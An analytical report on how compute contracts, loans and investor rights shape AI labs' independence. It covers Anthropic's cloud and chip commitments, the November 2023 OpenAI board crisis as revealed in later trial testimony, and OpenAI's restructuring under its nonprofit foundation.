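If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. If the Amazon payments fell evenly over the ten years, at $11 billion a year, and Anthropic stopped using Amazon in May 2028, it would still owe about $88 billion. Moving to a rival that offered the same capacity for $6 billion a year would raise its annual bill to $17 billion, and even free capacity would only match the cost of staying. Until these contracts end, Anthropic cannot put much pressure on Amazon or Google by threatening to move its existing work elsewhere.

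The contracts also weaken the partners' threats, since a cloud company that withheld promised capacity would risk a breach and could lose its guaranteed payments. The partners' leverage therefore lies mainly in capacity that Anthropic has yet to buy. The two sides bargain over new capacity often, and well before any contract comes up for renewal. Google and Anthropic, for example, signed their deal in March 2026 and were still amending it in October.

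Anthropic can buy more freedom to change compute partners by making short-term commitments, but these are expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on compute under such commitments. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that this cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic gave the extra expense as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

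Much of that flexible supply seems to come from a rival, SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok models. SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the third quarter from one unnamed customer, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The SpaceXAI contracts are the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but from early 2027 SpaceXAI can leave just as easily, and Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity worth about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX would suffer too, since that customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue for the quarter.

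### Loans that come with chips

Some suppliers also lend or invest money on terms that favour their own hardware. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and supplies them to Anthropic, offers to lend up to $42 billion for rent on equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. Anthropic cannot use that money to rent Nvidia's chips from another supplier. The loan carries 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

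Outside lenders also finance Anthropic's compute through special-purpose companies, which buy TPUs with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic. Forkast puts this debt at $71 billion, with Broadcom guaranteeing part of the value of the chips behind about $30 billion of it. These leases tie Anthropic to a particular type of chip for years, even though it isn't leasing the chips from a cloud company.

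Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until the end of 2030. The money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses the revenue targets. A long delay to a major model for safety reasons could therefore cost Anthropic a loan as well as sales. The condition puts little pressure on Anthropic for now, because Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, had drawn none of the money by the end of June, and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

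Money does not generally seem to keep labs with their partners. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's data-centre plans to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. If that is right, a lab that wanted to change partner would have more trouble finding working chips and power than finding a lender.

### Smaller suppliers

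Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, could give labs an alternative to the hyperscalers. In August 2026 Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a neocloud that had just launched (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, saw the deal as a way for Anthropic to avoid relying too much on any one supplier.

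Contracts with alternative suppliers protect a lab only if those suppliers deliver. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments either includes a right to end the deal or depends on conditions such as the supplier's ability to raise money. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that amount after September 2027, so doubts about these suppliers threaten its future alternatives much more than its current service. Two neoclouds, Lambda and Nscale, together account for up to $79.5 billion, and both deals are in doubt.

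Big companies also back some of the smaller cloud providers. The chip maker Nvidia, an investor in Anthropic, was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of Nscale's debt for a data centre that Anthropic plans to use, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. In November, Patience reports, Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds, and that its commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity. Anthropic's access to this alternative to the hyperscalers may therefore depend partly on a decision by Nvidia, another of its partners.

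### Independence or several dependences?

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If that were literally true, Anthropic could respond to pressure from any one partner by moving its work to the others.

Anthropic runs Claude on all its main chip types and sells it through three clouds, which OpenAI could not do under its contracts until 2026. Serving customers is probably quite easy to move to another provider, because each request is short and separate. Training is harder to move. In a funding statement that the investor GIC republished in 2026, Anthropic still called Amazon's cloud its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

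Anthropic's suppliers also overlap. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, designs the chips that Broadcom supplies, sells Claude and competes with it through Gemini. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google and the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases that Rijo lists total about $283 billion, nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments. This excludes another $125–150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to buy for 2028 to 2031. Up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's deals with other companies rely on Nvidia chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the chips in these deals, including Google's.

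Spreading Anthropic's work across several suppliers therefore protects it well if a single cloud company raises prices or favours its own models when allocating new capacity. It offers less protection if a partner behind several of those suppliers, such as Google or Nvidia, changes its terms. Patience concludes that having several suppliers protects Anthropic but leaves the hyperscalers with "considerable say over its costs".

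Anthropic has responded with a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases its own chips in data centres that other companies build and run. It books the buildings early and chooses most of the chips later, which should give it more freedom to change chip family. But Anthropic began signing these leases around the end of September 2026 and has not yet shown that the plan can replace a hyperscaler.

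### Can partners replace labs?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2026 that every model is substitutable. He has an interest in saying so, because Microsoft sells a platform on which models compete and would like to pay less for each of them, but Microsoft's conduct is consistent with the claim. It has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, invests in Anthropic and sells Claude, and has been free since October 2025 to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Amazon now also has deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

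A cloud company's customers can switch models more easily than a lab can switch cloud companies. A business that buys models through Azure or Amazon can often try another by changing a setting and testing the results, while keeping the same supplier and bill. A lab that wants to leave Amazon has to rewrite software, find scarce chips and keep paying the minimum it committed to spend. If models are close in quality, a cloud company can replace a lab's product much faster than the lab can replace the cloud company's data centres.

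A lab with a clearly better model can resist a partner more easily, at least until rivals catch up. All three major cloud providers sell Claude even though each has its own models, which suggests that they would lose customers without it. This gives a safety-minded lab an incentive to release sooner, because a board that delays its best model for long enough loses some of the bargaining power it would need to defend the delay.

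## What did the OpenAI crisis of November 2023 show?

In November 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive cloud provider. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. By the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The dismissal is the clearest case so far of a lab's governing body acting against a partner's wishes, and it is cited both by people who fear partners' influence and by people who welcome it.

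Much of the best evidence came out later, through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the charitable mission he had funded and that Microsoft had helped them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026, and most of the people at the centre of the crisis testified under oath.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors sided with OpenAI after less than two hours because Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). The court therefore never ruled on whether Microsoft had improperly influenced the nonprofit. The testimony is still the best record of the November 2023 crisis, though Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents and most of the witnesses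 had money or a reputation to protect.

### What the board had the right to do

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The nonprofit controlled the business beneath it, so a majority of four directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

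Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Its one formal power was the right to approve "Major Decisions", which it gained through its 2019 investment. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reported that these decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure and any merger or dissolution. They needed approval from investors who had supplied a majority of the money, and Microsoft had supplied 85%, which gave it an effective veto. GeekWire's examples did not include choosing a chief executive. At the trial Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*.

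The board therefore had the formal authority to do what it did, and Microsoft had no vote with which to undo it.

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

On Thursday 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Murati that evening. Toner testified that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side and had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

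On Friday, Murati phoned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon that he was fired. In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman as a director. He resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that many more employees were promising to follow Altman and Brockman out.

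By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could register when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that Microsoft could fund the subsidiary and use it to support Altman in whatever way he needed, and Nadella passed the message to Altman.

Over the same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei as chief executive. Toner testified that she thought the idea was worth considering among a set of difficult options. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

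Murati was by then trying to bring Altman back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new arrangement, but he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. The board then replaced Murati with Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear and publicly stood by its decision to remove Altman. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

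On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed it within days. Murati signed first, and Sutskever added his name four days after he signed Altman's dismissal. That Monday evening Nadella signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance, according to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023).

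On Tuesday Altman negotiated his return while texting Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should sit on the new board. OpenAI announced that night that he would return as chief executive, without a board seat, replacing Shear, who had held the job for about two days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman also faced an internal investigation into his conduct (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*).

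### What the sworn evidence changed

In testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner attributed Altman's removal to a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. The board's brief explanation in 2023 had led many outsiders to suspect a dispute over a dangerous technical breakthrough instead.

*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes McCauley confirming six incidents that contributed to the decision to fire Altman. Four concerned safety oversight, including delays in adding an AI safety expert to the board and a test release of GPT-4 in India that skipped an internal safety review. The other two were Altman's failure to tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT and a false account of something McCauley had said about Toner. Murati called her own complaints "completely management related", though she also testified that Altman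 had made a false statement to her about a safety review.

The board was therefore trying to remove an executive whose information it no longer trusted. This resembles the problem Aghion and Tirole described, in which a superior with formal authority depends on a subordinate for the facts. Because the board was not blocking a particular model, the crisis is a somewhat indirect test of what would happen if a board delayed a release on safety grounds.

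The testimony also showed that much of the board's case came from Murati. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. Staff who saw her name at the top of their letter did not know that she had supplied this material.

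The letter was also not entirely independent of Altman. In Sunday night's messages, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. This does not mean the staff's anger was insincere.

Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors was another surprise, because Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat. The messages from Tuesday show him rejecting Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Scott's reaction to Greene was "Strong strong no". According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors, and that the board could have ignored him. When a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done if its recommendations were ignored, Nadella answered, "None",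 according to The American Bazaar.

Microsoft had less success in getting people onto the board. None of the 13 or 14 candidates it suggested joined at first, though one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, joined in March 2024. Summers became a director even though Smith thought him "too risky". Neither Greene nor Gordon became a director, but nobody has shown that they would have without Microsoft's objections. Microsoft's contracts gave it no say in choosing the new board, but Altman gave it one by asking for its opinion.

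### What would have happened without Microsoft?

Several pressures acted on the board at once. Asking how events might have gone without each one helps separate Microsoft's influence from the rest, though the answers can only be guesses.

The staff revolt began before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Without the offer, Altman and Brockman would probably have started a new company. Nadella testified that he was worried by people already talking about one because he wanted to "hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Investors would surely have backed it, but it would have needed months to find chips and train its own models. Staff would have had to trade their OpenAI shares for shares in a company that barely existed.

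Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk for OpenAI's employees. They would have had working data centres, the same colleagues and a promise to match the value of their OpenAI shares, which Microsoft estimated would cost it about $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the most it offered at $29 billion. Almost the whole staff could therefore threaten to leave together within a week. Without the offer, the board would probably still have faced a revolt, but a slower and smaller one, and it might have had time to explain itself or reach a compromise. Nobody knows how many of those who signed would have left, because signing did not commit them to leaving.

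Microsoft's control of compute seems to have helped Altman's side less directly than by making Microsoft an attractive alternative employer. Press reports at the time said that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of it as cloud services, so it could have slowed OpenAI down by withholding the rest. None of the reported testimony describes a threat to do so, and Nadella said he had tried to assure customers that their service would continue. Even if OpenAI had owned its data centres, the board would have had few people left to use them.

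Microsoft's licence probably did more to weaken the board. In 2022 Nadella had complained to his finance chief that Microsoft was spending heavily while "all the IP is with OpenAI". According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft rights to all the technology OpenAI developed before or during its term, except AGI. Microsoft could therefore keep selling its products if OpenAI collapsed, and the new subsidiary would not have had to start from nothing. In the bargaining example, a licence like this gives the partner a good outside option.

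The licence also weakened the board's last resort, letting the company fail. Sutskever recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner replied, in substance, that this could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. That position makes sense if closing a lab stops or slows its work. But with Microsoft holding a licence and offering everyone a job, the work would have continued inside a company where the nonprofit had no authority. Without the licence, the directors' willingness to lose the company would have been a more serious threat to both Altman and Microsoft.

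Nadella nonetheless preferred to have OpenAI back as it was. He said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. At the trial, he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. That may be literally true, but if Altman's messages are accurate, Nadella was already helping to reject the board's terms on Sunday.

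### What would have happened without the board's other problems?

Some of the pressure came from employees' financial interests, not from Microsoft's role as a supplier. Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that press reports said would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate averages more than $32 million for each of 770 people, though the holdings were surely very unequal.

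Sutskever's vested stake alone was worth about $4 billion. He testified that he had not been worried about losing it and had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. If employees had owned no shares, many would still have objected, but it is hard to believe that 97% would have signed the letter. Any investor willing to buy the shares would have created the same incentive, so this pressure came from the way OpenAI paid its staff.

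Loyalty to Altman explains the first resignations better than it explains the letter. Brockman left on the Friday, before anyone knew what would happen to the shares. Murati and Sutskever signed the letter even though both had complained about Altman at length. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process could not be trusted (Robertson, Lopatto and Field 2026, earlier in the same live coverage). Colleagues might not have resigned on the first night for a less popular chief executive, but by Monday people who distrusted Altman were also signing to keep the company alive.

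The board's failure to explain Altman's dismissal was the problem its directors could most easily have avoided. They had a long memo but published only one vague reason. Nadella testified that he asked them for the reason and never got a specific answer. Sutskever said that the process was rushed, the directors were inexperienced and their legal advice was poor. He had kept the discussions from Altman because he expected Altman to "find a way to make them disappear", and he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

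According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to legitimise its decision to dismiss Altman before she would serve as interim chief executive, and did not see that she could do this herself. Murati could have told her team that her own complaints had helped cause the dismissal. If she had done so on Friday, the staff might have split, and Microsoft's offer would then have attracted only some of them instead of nearly the whole company. But better communication might not have changed Nadella's mind. He texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the dismissal, to say he had "one idea", and by that evening his lawyers had the new subsidiary ready.

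### A board that could not win, or a board that lost its staff?

Those who blame OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for the board's defeat can point out that Microsoft had no vote, yet most of the directors who had acted against its wishes were gone by Tuesday night. Meanwhile, Microsoft's executives were discussing their successors with Altman, whom the directors had dismissed. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, whom Gioino (2026) quotes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, argues that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman stayed, and the board members and several leading researchers who worried most about safety left. Fried attributes the reversal to the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft. However, his explanation applies to any board that can overrule investors and does not depend on Microsoft being OpenAI's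 supplier.

The new board's make-up also fits this reading. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a mature board that would make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up", GeekWire reported. A partner can want a steadier board and still recommend people who are unlikely to put safety ahead of the business.

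On the other reading, Microsoft rescued an organisation endangered by its own directors. Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to Google or Musk. If they had scattered, the nonprofit would have controlled very little. Instead it kept legal control of a working company, and Microsoft did not take a voting seat. A week later, the plan was still to enlarge the board without giving seats to Microsoft or other investors, according to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*.

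The evidence supports parts of both readings. The directors lost the staff largely through their own secrecy and haste, and a better-prepared board might have kept Murati on its side. But Microsoft's offer made the damage almost impossible to repair, because it gave 750 people somewhere else to work before the directors could win any of them back. The case is strong evidence that a partner can defeat a board by offering to hire its staff, as Hart and Moore's theory predicts, but much weaker evidence that a partner can get its way by threatening to withhold chips.

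The crisis also does not show how a board would fare in a narrower dispute. Delaying a model for three months would not remove the chief executive or put the whole company at risk, so employees would have less reason to revolt and Microsoft would have less reason to spend $25 billion. But the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley knew how quickly a dispute could drive the staff to leave.

Microsoft pushed for a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis. It gave the seat up in July 2024, saying it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed it, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft kept its approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure, and these rights became important when OpenAI decided to reorganise.

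## How did OpenAI's nonprofit control change as its partnerships were renegotiated?

OpenAI's nonprofit has had the legal power to choose who runs the business since it created a for-profit company in 2019. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended that power, but it dropped the plan after two state attorneys general intervened. The nonprofit's other rights shrank in successive deals. It lost the ability to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology, and it exchanged a claim on all profits above a fixed limit for an ordinary shareholding.

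### The capped-profit company of 2019

Until 2019, OpenAI was solely a nonprofit, with donors but no investors. That March it created a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn no more than a fixed multiple of their investment. Any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Capping returns should give investors less reason to push for faster growth.

In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court documents, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on Microsoft's investment returns was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining". She also expected Microsoft to make far more from its Azure cloud business, which the cap did not limit, than from any capped return.

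Microsoft's first $1 billion investment also gave it the right to veto changes to OpenAI's structure and the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disclosed the appointment right in a footnote to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft never used the appointment right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. Using it would have given Microsoft a vote on the board that was supposed to be free to overrule partners.

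### The 2023 investment

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, the nonprofit's formal control stayed much the same. A management company wholly owned by the nonprofit still ran the business, and the CMA found that Microsoft's votes covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, under an agreement lasting about eight years.

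In practice Microsoft had more influence over commercial decisions than these terms suggest. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's partnerships, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to meet a $100 million revenue target for 2022 to keep Microsoft's money coming. The company expanded its sales operation in response.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was better informed about OpenAI's main product than some of the nonprofit directors who had the legal power to stop it. In January 2023 Altman texted Nadella to ask whether he had a preference for when ChatGPT's paid version should launch, and Nadella answered that sooner was best. Altman was already aiming for the end of that month because OpenAI was short of capacity, so the reply probably changed little. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had learned about ChatGPT's original launch from Twitter.

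### The AGI clause

The nonprofit's strongest protection against Microsoft was a contract term called the AGI clause. When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license it "some of our pre-AGI technologies." *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the clause as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to GeekWire, if OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to future models, which suggests that it would have kept the earlier ones.

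The clause mattered for safety because it would have let the nonprofit hold back a model knowing that Microsoft could not release it instead. It also affected bargaining long before any declaration, because Microsoft could not count on a permanent licence while a board on which it had no vote might one day end its access to new models.

How useful this was depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what systems can do compared with people. But The Information reported in December 2024, in an article that Willison quotes, that the 2023 agreement used a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

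The $100 billion test made the AGI clause a poor safety tool. A model could be dangerous long before it could earn that much, and the board could not have declared AGI just to keep such a model from Microsoft. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion, so the clause was of no practical use to the directors who dismissed Altman that November. It might have helped a later board, because whether a system is "able" to earn $100 billion is a forecast that the two companies could have disputed for years.

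### The plan to end nonprofit control

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to raise money on more conventional terms than a capped-profit company could offer. On 27 December the nonprofit's board announced plans to turn the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have kept a significant shareholding but lost its oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

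The board was therefore offering to give up its own power, even though a large majority of its directors were outsiders. By January 2025, Altman was the only one of its ten members who also worked for the company. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him in November 2023 had left the board.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan emerged. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but by then it had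 already agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Jennings credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her office and Bonta's. Her account is plausible, though politicians have an incentive to claim credit, because the board had just proposed the opposite and either attorney general could have gone to court. Bonta made that threat fairly clear when he told Fortune (2025) that, given the concessions, his office would "not be in court opposing" the revised plan.

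### How Microsoft used its consent right

The revised plan also needed Microsoft's agreement. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. But he confirmed that Microsoft's right to approve major decisions covered the conversion to a public benefit corporation.

OpenAI was also short of time, because investors led by SoftBank had made their funding conditional on OpenAI completing the reorganisation by the end of 2025. Microsoft could therefore put that money at risk by not signing. If the talks failed, Microsoft would still have its existing contract, which gave it an exclusive licence and ran until 2030. In the bargaining model's terms, Microsoft had a good outside option, while OpenAI had a bad one.

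OpenAI had complained about this right a year earlier, telling the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA removed the details from its published decision for commercial reasons. It described the right as a type of financial investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was "consistent with a high degree of influence". OpenAI was bargaining with Microsoft at the time and had a reason to make its partner look overbearing.

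The talks took nearly a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Microsoft 27% Stake, Completes For-Profit Shift* (2025). Much of the argument was about how many shares Microsoft should get for its capped claim on OpenAI's profits. Morgan Stanley, Microsoft's adviser, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, OpenAI's adviser, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would probably have helped Microsoft. For example, a hypothetical $80 billion claim would be 45% of a company worth $177 billion but 23% of one worth $353 billion.

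On 11 September 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum that set Microsoft's stake at 32.5% and gave them 45 days to finish the deal. New investment diluted the stake to about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, by the time the reorganisation closed on 28 October.

OpenAI listed the other terms when it announced the deal:

- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
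- Microsoft's access to the confidential methods behind the models lasts until 2030, or until a panel of experts confirms AGI if that comes first.
- Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI is declared, limits on computing power apply.
- OpenAI may release some models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.
- OpenAI's consumer hardware falls outside Microsoft's licence.

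Microsoft also gained OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment.

Most of what Microsoft gained is useful mainly to a supplier or a competitor, as the theory of supplier power would predict. None of the announced terms weakened the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, and the reported testimony does not show that Microsoft asked for this. But Microsoft gained rights to models made after AGI, which the old AGI clause would have denied it.

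### What the Foundation controls now

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company in the reorganisation, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Before the reorganisation, it would have received everything left after investors reached their caps. It now shares any gains with the other shareholders in proportion to its holding.

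The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, through a separate class of stock called Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they have no general vote. The Foundation can remove directors too, but the terms that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) use the word "sole" only for appointment. Other shareholders may therefore also have some power to remove a director, though they could not choose the replacement.

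OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, merge, sell its material assets, or create most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors. The published list of actions that need approval does not mention cloud contracts or technology licences, so Group's directors can agree to such deals without separate approval from the Foundation, unless a deal amounts to a sale of the company's assets.

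The Foundation can give up its Class N shares if its board chooses. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to give up its power over appointments, change the mission, or let someone else take control. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. How much it protects the nonprofit will depend on whether future attorneys general are willing to sue a company that brings jobs and tax revenue to California.

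### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having a veto over releases. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can demand changes or stop a release even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Executives therefore can't override it by pointing to a test result or loosening the safety policy. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

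Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors receive, including any extra information on safety. This access addresses part of the information problem Aghion and Tirole described, but Kolter still depends on what executives decide to tell the board.

Because the committee belongs to the Foundation, OpenAI Group's shareholders cannot abolish it. The Foundation's board can change the committee's powers, but must give California's attorney general advance notice of any important change.

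Microsoft's licence creates a gap in these powers. The committee oversees OpenAI and the companies it controls, which do not include Microsoft. Microsoft's rights cover model weights and architecture as well as finished products, so it might still be able to use a model that the committee had stopped OpenAI from releasing. The guardrails attached to models made after AGI might prevent that, but neither company explained in the announcement what they are or who enforces them. The full contract may contain other limits.

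According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, saw two "silver linings" in the deal. The committee can halt releases, and directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI defends the overlap between the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". One advantage is that directors who serve on both boards know the business they are supposed to control. But directors are unlikely to dismiss themselves, so the Foundation's power to replace OpenAI Group's directors protects it mainly against shareholders who want to appoint their own.

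California's terms require directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties. They also gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have a second director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation chose Paul Christiano and gave him a seat on the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded a nonprofit research centre and advised the US government on testing AI models. He still has the government role, but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

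The choice partly addresses the complaint that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis lacked a background in safety. But Christiano and Kolter have no vote on Group's board, and they have two of the nine votes on the Foundation's board if its other members have not changed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. His account leaves out November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its power to fire CEO Sam Altman. The directors reversed that decision within five days, so the episode is weak evidence of effective control.

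### The end of the AGI clause

The October 2025 agreement kept a version of the AGI clause but weakened it considerably. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models either way.

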